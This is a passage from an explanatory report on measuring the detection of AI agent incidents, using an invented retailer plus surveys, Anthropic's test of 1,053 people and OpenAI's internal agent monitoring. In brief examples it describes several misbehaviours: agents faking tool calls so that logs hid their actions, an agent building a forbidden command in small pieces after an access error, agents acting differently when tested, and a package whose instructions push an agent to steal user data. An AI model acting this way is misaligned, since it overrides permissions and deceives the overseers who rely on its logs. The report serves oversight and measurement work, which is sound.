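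The median is less affected by the three missing incidents than the mean is. With 20 incidents, the median is 14.5 days, halfway between the tenth and eleventh delays of 9 and 20 days, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the length of the longest delays. But the firm doesn't know that the three incidents exist, so it can't calculate this median either without first estimating how many incidents it misses.

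The firm can at least correct for late discoveries. It should assign each incident to the quarter in which it began, label the first figure provisional, and publish a revised one after a fixed period, such as six months. If it instead assigned incidents to the quarter of discovery, the five late ones would count against later quarters, and detection would seem to get worse when the firm was uncovering its old problems.

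Detection time is also hard to measure when an incident began before the oldest surviving log. Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days and warns that victims with the usual 90 days of logs cannot see how they began. Suppose the retailer deletes its logs after 90 days and dates each older incident from the earliest surviving entry. The delays of 110, 130 and 150 days would all be recorded as 90, and the mean would fall from 36.8 days to 29.7. The retailer should report such delays as "at least 90 days".

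The same incidents show why it helps to record who found each one. Suppose the monitor found the seven quickest, staff found the next three, and customers reported the slowest two. At the end of the quarter, customers account for 2 of 12 incidents, or 17%. If customers also report the five late ones, their share rises to 7 of 17, or 41%, and the median delay for the incidents they reported is 90 days. The monitor's median remains 1 day because it doesn't include incidents the monitor missed.

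### Mean, median and total

Without the single 30-day incident, the retailer's first mean would fall from 6.25 days to 4.1, and the median would stay at 2. Software operations teams have the same well-known problem with recovery times. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulations to argue that averages such as the mean time to recovery are poorly suited to making decisions or following trends.

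According to a summary by FireHydrant, which sells incident-management software, Davidovič simulated incidents for three companies, built in an improvement that always worked, and compared the mean times with and without it. Despite the improvement, the mean time got longer in 38% of the runs for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third. Slides by Nash report that the records behind the simulation included 173, 103 and 609 incidents respectively from 2019. The mean was most reliable for the company with the most incidents. With only twelve incidents a quarter, the retailer should expect its mean to be much less reliable than any of these.

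Courtney Nash and the software company Verica reached a similar view from public incident reports, which they collected in the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID). *Tales from the VOID* (Nash, 2022) used nearly 2,000 reports from 660 organisations, and Verica based a second report on nearly 10,000 incidents from just under 600 companies. In the first report, as InfoQ recounts, 53% of incidents appeared to outsiders to be over within two hours and a minority lasted far longer, so the mean duration describes neither group.

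According to Dark Reading, mean time to repair comes from manufacturing, where parts wear out predictably and repair times are reasonably consistent. Nash argues that in software the metric can cause false confidence or needless worry. She also says in her slides that two incidents of the same length can differ greatly in how much surprise and uncertainty people faced.

This work concerns recovery time, and the VOID contains only incidents that companies chose to write about in public. The argument about the mean still applies to detection, because detection delays are just as uneven. Detection times also leave out incidents that nobody has found. This is a smaller problem for recovery times because customers usually notice an outage.

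The median has a weakness of its own, which is that it pays no attention to how bad the worst cases are. If the retailer's five late discoveries had each taken 1,000 days, the median would still be 6. Brooker (2026) explains, also for recovery times, why the long cases deserve more weight. A client is more likely to run into a long outage than a short one, so the typical outage that clients experience is longer than the mean outage. The gap grows with the variance, a measure of how widely the durations spread around their mean. The same reasoning works for undetected incidents if harm builds up at a steady rate until someone notices:

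delay behind the average harmful action = mean delay + variance of the delays / mean delay

This gives 6.25 + 80.7/6.25 = 19.2 days for the retailer's first twelve incidents and about 105 days for all 17. Half of the incidents were detected within 6 days, but the average wrongful refund came from an incident that lasted more than three months.

The total is easier to explain to a manager. The twelve incidents went unnoticed for a combined 75 days and all 17 for a combined 625 days, so the five late discoveries account for 88% of the undetected time. The retailer should publish the median, the total and the longest delay, and list the individual delays when there are only a dozen or two.

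Some critics want to drop these measures altogether. In *Measuring Incident Duration*, jabenninghoff, who has worked with cybersecurity incident data, calls this a mistake and asks how many incidents an organisation needs before it can detect a change in duration. This is a better response to Davidovič's result than giving up on measurement, because the result depends on the number of incidents. A firm with only twelve incidents a quarter, though, will learn more by reading through each one than by comparing averages.

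### Dwell times in ordinary intrusions

Security investigators have the longest record of measuring detection. Mandiant's figures for 2025 come from over 500,000 hours of incident investigations. According to Kutscher, the median dwell time rose to 14 days from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically obtain remote jobs under false identities.

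Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to more cases in which intruders stayed hidden for long periods, often in network equipment that standard monitoring doesn't cover. Victims therefore didn't necessarily become slower at finding the same kind of intruder. Over the same year, the share of victims that first found the evidence themselves rose from 43% to 52%, an improvement that the median alone doesn't show.

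A press report reposted by longform.social gives a median detection time of 9 days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. This doesn't prove that internal detection saves 16 days, since the intrusions that escape a victim's own monitoring are probably better hidden.

These figures share the weakness of the retailer's first row, because Mandiant can investigate only intrusions that somebody has found. Most of those intrusions also involve outside attackers, not a company's own agents. The North Korean workers may be the closest parallel to a misbehaving agent, since both use access that the organisation gave them and much of what they do looks like ordinary work. If agents that misuse their access are equally hard to spot, a median detection time of a few days for agent incidents may mean the firm is finding only the obvious ones.

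### Surveys on agent incidents

Evidence on agents in ordinary companies comes mostly from surveys, and security vendors paid for the two main ones. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 58% of respondents needed five hours or longer to detect and respond to agent incidents. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance collected 445 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025 and did the analysis itself.

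Respondents gave their own estimates, and some probably had little evidence for them. 47% said that their organisation had experienced an agent incident in the past year. If the 58% is a share of all respondents, at least 11% of respondents gave a time without a recent incident to base it on. 16% had high confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or none, which left them poorly placed to estimate how long detection takes.

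In the survey that Cequence commissioned from the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, 32% of the 202 leaders said they could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, SecureWorld reports. Another 55% said they would need hours and manual steps, 8% would catch it only at a scheduled review, and 4% would find out only after measurable damage. These answers reflect what respondents believe they could do, and the same respondents judged their own controls poorly. While 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% limited each agent's access to its task.

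Neither survey separates detection from the response that follows, so a firm can't use either as a benchmark for detection time alone. The answers to both indicate that most organisations would need hours at least, and agents can do a great deal in that time. According to Dubach, the agents in the July attack took about 17,600 actions that investigators could recover. Over four and a half days, that is about 163 an hour, or roughly 800 in five hours, though Forlini notes that most of the actions failed. A firm whose agents work this fast should record how many hours passed and how many actions an agent took before recognition.

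In roughly 4% of the organisations in the Cequence survey, a customer or outside partner was the first to alert the organisation. In Mandiant's investigations, someone other than the victim noticed first in 48% of cases. Organisations may really find it easier to detect agent incidents themselves, because they run the agents and can read their logs. But Mandiant's figure comes from examining each intrusion, while the survey figure depends on what managers knew and were willing to report.

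## Estimating what the measures miss

The invented retailer doesn't know how many violations its monitor missed, how many bad requests its reviewers approved, or how many incidents are still running. It can estimate these numbers by planting bad actions to see whether the monitor and reviewers catch them, by checking a random sample of actions that nothing flagged, or by comparing the findings of two independent detectors.

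### Planting bad requests

A planted test is a known bad action that the organisation inserts without warning. To test its reviewers, the retailer could write 50 refund requests that a careful person would reject and mix them into the normal queue over a month. It should set the payment system to refuse these refunds, so that a mistaken approval costs nothing. Suppose the reviewers reject 7 of the 50:

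catch rate = 7 / 50 = 14%

With so few tests, the measured catch rate depends heavily on luck. The 95% interval, the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7% to 26%. If the reviewers had rejected 28 of 200, the catch rate would still be 14%, but the interval would narrow to about 10% to 19%.

Even with the wider interval, the planted requests can show whether a team is more like Team A or Team B, which the retailer's 3% rejection rate could not. Team A, with a 90% catch rate, would reject about 45 of the 50 planted requests, and Team B, with a 10% catch rate, would reject about 5. A team that rejects 7 is probably like Team B and almost certainly not like Team A.

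The catch rate also helps to estimate how many real bad requests got through. Suppose a judge goes through the month's 60 rejections and finds that only 2 were right:

bad requests = correct rejections / catch rate = 2 / 0.14 = 14

On this estimate, the reviewers approved about 12 bad requests. Team B actually approved 18 of 20. Dividing by the two ends of the interval instead gives 8 to 29 bad requests, and even this range understates the uncertainty because the 2 is a small number.

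The retailer would struggle to find enough real violations to measure the catch rate on them. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) explains that the precision of a catch rate depends on the number of known violations in the test, and that random sampling finds few when violations are rare. At 200 violations in 100,000 actions, the retailer would have to read about 25,000 actions to find 50.

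The catch rate depends heavily on which violations the firm plants. In Yan's experiment, the 34 people who decided every action themselves rejected a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but a call to the airport only 12% of the time. A firm could greatly raise or lower its catch rate by choosing between such cases. The retailer should therefore base its planted violations on ones it has had, and report a separate catch rate for each kind.

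It should also plant some requests that look odd but are fine, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 bad ones. Catching more bad cases can mean flagging more legitimate ones. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, one detector caught 26% of the bad cases when allowed to flag about 1% of legitimate sessions, and 69% when allowed to flag 20%.

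### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic reported the largest published test of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it told them was a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or rejected its requests as usual. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. Anthropic also ran its auto mode classifier on the same commands.

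| The 1,053 dangerous commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% and the classifier 89%. If every command had needed approval from both, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, because the classifier caught 937 and the testers caught only 6 that it missed.

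The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A firm that ran all its planted tests at the start of the working day would therefore overstate its reviewers' catch rate. The retailer should spread its tests across the day and record how many requests the reviewer had handled before each one.

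The sample is large enough to make 13.6% fairly precise for these testers (the 95% interval is about 12% to 16%), but not for other people. The testers weren't protecting their own code, which probably made them less careful. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison also lacks false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show how many acceptable commands each side would have stopped.

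The commands were also clearly dangerous, and many harmful ones aren't. Willison (2026), a blogger who writes about AI coding tools, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison's example of a harder case is an outside software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the package's tests, using a malicious tool that steals the user's data. Little about that command would lead a tired developer or a classifier to reject it.

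The catch rate was much higher in Yan's experiment, where people who decided every action stopped about 60% of the overreach. The two tests used different people, actions and payment. Bad requests were also more frequent in Yan's study, making up 7 of the 18 requests, while Anthropic's had one per session.

### Fake threats in airport luggage

Real bombs and guns almost never appear in airport luggage, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices. This gives screeners more frequent feedback on their detection than real threats could. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

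The planted images aren't always convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from one European airport. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or because it lay somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays but only 8% for images of bags.

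Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the figure probably overstates how often screeners would catch a real threat, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider it a fair way to compare screeners, since earlier research found that people who do well on planted images also do well on a certification test.

The retailer can check its planted requests before using them. It could mix 20 of them with 20 real ones and ask a supervisor from another team to pick out the fakes. Guessing would be right about half the time, so if the supervisor gets 35 of 40 right, the planted requests look artificial.

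Planting bad requests also makes them more common in what reviewers see. The retailer's 2,000 monthly requests include 20 bad ones, or 1%. Adding 50 plants raises the share to 70 of 2,050, or 3.4%, which may make reviewers more alert. Airports want this effect, but it means that the measured catch rate holds only while the tests continue. A firm that tests for one month a year will learn only how its reviewers behave in that month. The firm should also leave the plants out of its ordinary rejection rate.

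### Timed drills

The retailer can test detection time in the same way, by staging a small incident and timing the response. An employee outside the response team might use the refund agent's account to pay wrong refunds into a bank account the firm controls. A scripted action works better than asking an agent to misbehave, because some agents recognise tests and behave differently. The drills should start at random times, including nights and weekends, and end after a fixed period, such as 14 days, if nobody has noticed.

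Suppose the retailer runs ten drills. The monitor flags eight of them, and people recognise six as incidents, after 2, 5, 20, 26, 49 and 70 hours. Nobody recognises the other four within the 14 days. The median delay is 23 hours for the six recognised drills but about 60 hours for all ten, halfway between the fifth and sixth delays. If these had been real incidents, the firm could have calculated only the 23-hour median. With only ten drills, the true share that people would recognise could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

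The drills also show where detection fails. The monitor missed two of them, and people failed to act on two others that it flagged. Testing the monitor alone would have given an 80% catch rate, while the whole process caught 60%.

The difference can be much larger in big companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's reports that the company's internal monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. Other software filters the flagged transcripts before people review them. If the filters work well, those 50 are the most serious cases, but a high catch rate for the monitors doesn't show that people see the worst transcripts.

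*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, criticises Anthropic for not publishing how many synthetic attacks reach a human reviewer. Anthropic has published how often its monitors flag these attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. GovAI wants companies to report the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It says the results are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

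### Checking a sample of what nothing flagged

Planted tests measure how well the controls catch failures the firm thought of. An audit sample can find other kinds of failure. The firm draws actions at random from those that nothing flagged, and an independent reviewer examines each one.

Suppose the retailer checks 1,000 of its 99,440 unflagged actions and finds no violations. It can't conclude that there are none. If a share p of the unflagged actions were violations, the chance of drawing 1,000 clean ones would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so any smaller share could easily have produced the clean sample. A shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same answer for any sample with zero findings:

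highest plausible share = 3 / sample size = 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

highest plausible number of misses = 0.3% × 99,440 = about 300

The monitor found 160 violations and could have missed as many as 300, so its catch rate could be as low as 160/460, or 35%. It actually missed 40, a catch rate of 80%, but a sample of 1,000 would include none of those 40 about two times in three. To rule out more than 40 misses, the firm would need a sample of about 7,500 with no violations.

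A report should therefore publish the upper limit instead of zero. For example, one of the fraud checks in *Agentic Commerce Bench* raised no false alarms on 80 legitimate cases, and the paper reports the false-alarm rate as at most 3.8%.

The retailer will learn more from the same effort if it checks the actions where a miss would do the most damage. It has about 9,900 unflagged high-risk actions. Suppose an auditor checks 2,000 of them and finds seven violations:

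estimated misses = 7 / 2,000 × 9,900 = 35

A count of seven could easily have come from a process that averages anywhere from 2.8 to 14.4. Scaled up to 9,900 actions, that range becomes 14 to 71 missed violations. The monitor found 160 violations, so the firm would estimate the monitor's catch rate at 82%, with a range of 69% to 92%. At two minutes per audited action, the audit would take 67 hours.

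The estimate leaves out any misses among the 89,540 unflagged actions that are not high-risk. The firm could sample those too and weight each violation by the number of actions it represents. Each violation in the high-risk sample represents 4.95 actions (9,900/2,000). If the firm also checked 1,000 of the other actions, each violation there would represent about 90, so finding just one would raise the total estimate from 35 to 124. If it found none, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of about 270 violations in that group. Reporting the two groups separately avoids mixing a fairly good estimate with a very rough one.

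Pinterest uses a more elaborate version of this method to measure how many views go to posts that break its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Every day for over a year, it has drawn a random sample in which popular and risky-looking posts are more likely to appear, then weighted the results to undo that bias. The risk score only affects which posts enter the sample, and a separate model decides whether they break the rules. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that such reports are a poor substitute for sampling.

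Dobi and colleagues also show that mistakes by the auditor matter most when violations are rare. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the auditor wrongly condemns 0.1% of the acceptable ones, about half of the "violations" found will be false. For the retailer, the same error rate would produce about two false findings in 2,000 checks, so perhaps only five of the seven were real. If the firm knows the auditor's error rates, it can correct for them:

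true share = (share found − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 90%, the corrected share is (0.35% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.28%, which lowers the estimate from 35 to 28. Pinterest applies the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. A simpler option for the retailer is to have a second person recheck the seven findings, which would remove most false alarms but wouldn't catch violations the auditor missed.

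An audit also can't find what the records don't contain. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents learned to fake their tool calls, so the commands in the transcripts no longer matched what they had done. An auditor who read those transcripts could have found nothing wrong. The retailer should therefore draw its sample of refunds from the payment provider's list rather than the agents' own log.

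### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A firm can do the same with violations if two detectors look for them separately. Suppose the retailer's staff reported 20 violations during the month without seeing the monitor's flags, and the monitor had also found 16 of those 20. The monitor therefore caught 80% of the violations that staff reported. If it caught the same share of all violations, the total is:

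estimated violations = monitor's findings × staff reports / overlap = 160 × 20 / 16 = 200

The firm knows of 164 violations (160 + 20 − 16), so it would estimate that both detectors missed another 36, which happens to be the true number.

The method fails if the two detectors tend to notice the same things. Suppose staff mostly report obvious cases, such as a refund of £5,000, which the monitor also finds easy. Then 19 of their 20 reports might overlap:

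160 × 20 / 19 = 168

The estimate drops by 32, although the true number is still 200. If staff instead mainly reported problems in places the monitor covers badly, the overlap might be only 8, and the estimate would be 400.

The formula can be checked against Anthropic's test, which had a known total of 1,053 dangerous commands. People caught 143, the classifier caught 937, and 137 were caught by both. The formula gives 143 × 937 / 137 = 978, which is 7% too low. The error in the classifier's miss rate is much larger. The classifier missed 4% of the dangerous commands that people caught, but 11% of all of them. A firm that judged the classifier by the commands its staff caught would have understated the miss rate by more than half.

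The overlap is usually a small number, so chance also affects the estimate. With 15 overlapping reports the retailer's estimate would be 213, and with 17 it would be 188. Careless matching of records can distort the estimate too. If staff report a refund by customer name and the monitor records it by payment number, the firm may count one violation as two, which shrinks the overlap and inflates the estimate.

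The calculation leaves out violations that neither detector could find, so it is safest to treat the result as a minimum when the detectors are similar, and to compare it with an audit sample.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. After each session, a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and grades anything that seems to go against the user's intentions or the company's rules. The review takes place within 30 minutes of the end of the session, and the more serious cases go to people. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, summarises five months of results:

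- The system monitored tens of millions of sessions and covered at least 99.9% of the traffic.
- About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests.
- No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming against the company.
- The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and found others that they hadn't.

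These are good results, and few companies have published anything comparable. But none of them measures the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real work. In a separate test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real deployments in several respects.

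The coverage figure leaves up to 0.1% of traffic unmonitored. If OpenAI counted traffic in sessions, that would be up to 10,000 of every 10 million, ten times the number of moderate alerts. The unmonitored traffic comes mainly from bespoke and local setups, where agents may behave differently. Outside checks are useful because a company's own count can miss whole categories. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a trial assessment that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out inside Anthropic. METR found that the internal monitoring didn't cover traffic outside Claude Code and missed calls made by subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task.

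The 30-minute limit applies only to the review, so detection can take longer. An agent that breaks a rule in the first minute of a five-hour session may go unreviewed for five and a half hours, and someone still has to read the alert.

The absence of top-severity alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have caught most such cases. If it caught 10% of them, there would be a 5% chance of no alerts after 28 cases. If it caught 80%, two cases would probably have triggered an alert. OpenAI would have to plant realistic examples to find out which figure is closer to the true rate.

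The monitor caught everything that staff reported, so the two-detector formula implies that it missed nothing. The reliability of that estimate depends on the number of staff reports, which Tarre does not give. If employees had made 30 reports, the rule of three would allow a miss rate of up to 10%, even if the reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour.

They almost certainly weren't. GovAI argues that the agreement "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases of misbehavior". A reader of OpenAI's announcement also called staff reports a low bar and asked how the company tested its monitor against attacks designed to escape it. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor replied that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that the monitor should see the planning because OpenAI's models appeared to have little control over what they wrote in their reasoning.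 The researcher added that the company was giving high priority to attacking its own monitor and to training models to hide their reasoning, to see whether the monitor would still catch them.

The reply is plausible for deliberate, planned deception, as long as the models' reasoning stays readable. It is weaker for cruder evasion, which had already happened. In one case OpenAI described, after an "Access is denied" error, an agent tried to disguise suspicious content and build a forbidden command in small pieces so that no single step would look wrong. The monitor caught that attempt, but nobody knows how many similar ones it missed. The reply also doesn't cover an agent that oversteps by mistake. Such an agent has no plan to reveal, and the monitor may also judge its action reasonable.

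A related worry is that OpenAI was using its newest model to check agents built on similar models, which could share its blind spots. The researcher responded that several monitors, including older models, examined every session. This helps if the older models make different mistakes. But if OpenAI compared the monitors' flags to estimate how much they missed, the estimate would probably be too low, because models from the same company are likely to overlook some of the same things.

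## Reading the measures over time

A monthly figure can change because the agents or their supervisors changed, because of chance, or because the organisation started counting something different. Most reports compare this month with last month, which can't separate these explanations. The foreword to the NHS's *Making Data Count* (2022), a guide for staff in Britain's health service, notes that two data points can't show the trend or how much the figures vary naturally.

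### Small counts

The invented retailer averages 4 severe violations a month, counting those in the two worst of its four grades. Last month it had 8, double the average, which could be chance. If severe violations happen independently and at a steady rate, a month with 8 or more occurs about 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one such month in a year is 47%.

A control chart shows how much variation to expect. It plots each month's count around the long-run average, with a limit on either side. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015), a set of lecture slides, gives the usual limits for counts:

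upper limit = mean + 3 × √mean = 4 + 3 × 2 = 10

lower limit = mean − 3 × √mean = 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, which becomes 0

The month with 8 is therefore unremarkable. A month with 11 or more would fall outside the limit, which would happen by chance alone about once every 29 years.

The engineer Walter Shewhart developed these charts at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s. *Statistical Process Control* (Mohammed, 2024) explains the idea with handwriting. Seven letters that one person writes with the same pen in the same minute differ slightly, and studying the best and worst teaches nothing, because the same process produced them all. A letter written with the other hand looks clearly different and has a cause that somebody can find. The two kinds of variation need different responses. If the retailer looks for what went wrong in the month with 8, it will probably find something and fix the wrong thing.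 To lower the average of 4, it has to change how the agents normally work. It should still respond to each severe violation individually, whatever the chart shows.

The limits can be slow to reveal a change. If the true average doubled from 4 to 8, only 18% of months would exceed the upper limit of 10, so the chart would take five or six months on average to signal the change. A second rule helps detect lasting changes. According to Mohammed, six or more points in a row on the same side of the median are unusual, because the chance of six is less than 2%. After a doubling, about 90% of months would be above 4, so there would be an even chance that the first six all were.

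Charts also need more data than most firms have. Mohammed recommends 20 to 25 points before calculating limits, and *Sense and sensibility*, a study of control chart rules, recommends at least 12 and preferably 20 to 30. Collecting that many monthly counts would take about two years, and by then the retailer will probably have replaced its agents. Weekly counts would be quicker, but severe violations would average only about one a week, and the trade magazine Quality Digest notes that the usual limits work best when the expected count is at least 4 to 6. The retailer could instead chart all violations weekly. At 200 a month, or about 46 a week, it would have 20 usable points in five months.

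These formulas assume that violations are independent, but agents' violations often come in clusters, as when one agent opened five strangers' orders in a single task. If the retailer's 200 monthly violations were independent, the limits would be 158 and 242. If they came in 40 clusters of five, ordinary months would range from about 105 to 295, and a chart with the narrower limits would often raise false alarms. The firm can avoid this by charting the number of tasks with a violation instead.

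Some evidence suggests that the charts improve decisions. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions*, a study of how hospitals use control charts, notes that readers focus on the most extreme and most recent points even when these are ordinary variation, and that control limits reduce this habit. It also cites a randomised trial that linked the charts to fewer adverse surgical outcomes.

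### Very rare events

A chart of monthly counts is nearly useless when most months have no events. *SPC Charts for Rare Events*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of 2,193 births, 16 of which involved a baby deprived of oxygen. Most two-week periods had no cases. The chart's lower limit was zero, so the counts could not fall below it however good the results were.

The chapter suggests charting the gaps between events instead. For a gap counted in births, or in agent actions, the upper limit is:

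upper limit = mean gap + 3 × √(mean gap × (mean gap + 1))

For large gaps this threshold is about four times the mean gap. In the hospital's data, it took 518 births in a row without a case to signal an improvement. If one of the retailer's worst-grade violations happened every 100,000 actions on average, the firm would need 400,000 clean actions in a row, or four months at its current volume. Even with no improvement, about 2% of gaps would be that long by chance. Counting gaps in actions is better than counting them in days, because agents that do less work go more days between violations without being any safer.

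Gap charts mainly detect improvement. Their lower limit is also zero, so the chapter recommends keeping an ordinary rate chart next to them to detect deterioration. Gap charts can also show trends that rate charts miss. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* describes a year of anaesthetic cases, 97.5% of which met the standard, where trends appeared in a chart of the number of cases between failures but not in a chart of compliance rates.

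### When the mix of work changes

An overall rate can improve while the rate in every category gets worse. In this example, the retailer doubles the number of actions its agents take, and all the extra actions are low-risk. For simplicity, the example assumes that the retailer finds every violation.

| The invented firm | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk actions | 90 violations in 90,000 (0.10%) | 228 violations in 190,000 (0.12%) |
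| High-risk actions | 110 violations in 10,000 (1.10%) | 130 violations in 10,000 (1.30%) |
| All actions | 200 violations in 100,000 (0.20%) | 358 violations in 200,000 (0.18%) |

The overall rate fell because high-risk actions, which break the rules about eleven times as often, shrank from 10% of the work to 5%. To remove this effect, the firm can apply month two's rates to month one's mix:

adjusted rate = 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 1.30% = 0.24%

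With the mix held constant, the violation rate rose from 0.20% to 0.24%. The firm should publish the adjusted rate and the two separate rates, and use the same reference mix each month. Checking subgroups separately is standard advice for other AI systems too, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists it among the basic detection techniques.

Chance could still explain both rises. The limits for a rate narrow as the volume grows:

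limits = mean rate ± 3 × √(mean rate / number of actions)

If month one's rates were the long-run averages, the upper limits in month two would be 0.122% for low-risk actions and 1.41% for high-risk ones. Both groups are within their limits, though the low-risk group is only just inside. The retailer can't yet be sure of a deterioration, but it should not announce an improvement. Another month or two at the higher rates would settle the question.

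The groups also have to be narrow enough to show changes in the mix of work. If the agents' high-risk work moved from small refunds to deleting records, the high-risk rate alone would not show the change.

### New models, monitors and rules

When the firm changes what it runs or what it counts, the figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The simplest precaution is to keep a dated list of changes and mark each one with a vertical line on the chart.

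A new model is the most obvious break in the measures. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) points out that an agent's behaviour can shift after a prompt change or a model update even if nobody changes the code. The retailer should therefore record the model version and instruction version with every action. When it switches models, it could randomly assign half of a month's work to the old model and half to the new one. Both halves would cover the same customers and the same season, so any difference beyond chance would come from the model. With 50,000 actions each, the old model would produce about 100 violations, and the new one would have to produce about 130 before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase.

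After a switch, the firm has to decide whether to keep the old limits or calculate new ones. In the simulations in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026), fixed limits raised alarms about agents that were only learning, while limits that moved with recent data missed an agent that slowly turned bad. A reasonable compromise is to reset the limits only at a recorded change and keep comparing each new average with the original one.

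A new monitor can change the violation count much more than the agents' behavior does. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, so a firm that counted every flag as a violation would have seen its count fall by about 95%. Counting only confirmed violations reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a better monitor raised the retailer's catch rate from 80% to 95%, confirmed violations would rise from 160 to 190 although the agents still committed 200. A firm can correct for this by running both monitors on the same month and publishing both results. If the old logs survive, it can also run the new monitor on earlier months.

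When a boundary changes, as when a higher refund limit cut the retailer's violations from 200 to 140, the same month's cases also need to be checked under both the old and new rules. Software can do this with almost no extra work for machine-checkable rules, and people can relabel a sample of cases for the rest.

### Incidents that arrive late

Late discoveries raise the median detection time and also make the latest months appear to have fewer incidents. Epidemiologists face this problem when hospitals report cases late. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) arranges cases in a table by the date they occurred and the delay before they were reported, then estimates the cases not yet reported.

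Here is such a table for the invented retailer in a later half-year, when it has more agents and more incidents. It shows what the firm knows at the end of June, assuming that no incident is detected more than three months after it began.

| Month begun | Found the same month | One month later | Two months later | Three months later | Found so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
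| January | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| February | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| March | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| April | 4 | 4 | 2 | – | 10 | 11 |
| May | 5 | 3 | – | – | 8 | 11 |
| June | 4 | – | – | – | 4 | 10 |

The "found so far" column suggests that incidents have fallen by more than half since April. But in the three complete months, the firm found only 12 of 30 incidents (40%) in the month they began, 70% by the following month and 90% by the month after that. Dividing by these shares gives the last column:

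estimated total for June = 4 / 0.40 = 10

The number of incidents is probably flat. June's estimate is very rough. A count of 4 could easily come from an average anywhere between 1 and 10, which would put the total between 3 and 26. Johnson and colleagues measure the error by applying the method to past dates and comparing the estimates with what eventually arrived, and the retailer can do the same. In March, when it had found 3 incidents, the same 40% would have given an estimate of 7.5, and the eventual total was 9.

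The usual alternative is to warn readers to ignore the latest figures. *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, a study of New York City's COVID-19 cases in September 2020, argues that this wastes information as long as the pattern of delays is stable. That condition may not hold here, because the firm is trying to shorten the delay. If the retailer sped up detection and found 6 of June's 10 incidents by the end of the month, dividing by the old 40% would give 15, and better detection would look like a rise in incidents. The correction also can't account for incidents that nobody ever finds.

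### From 93% to 97% approval

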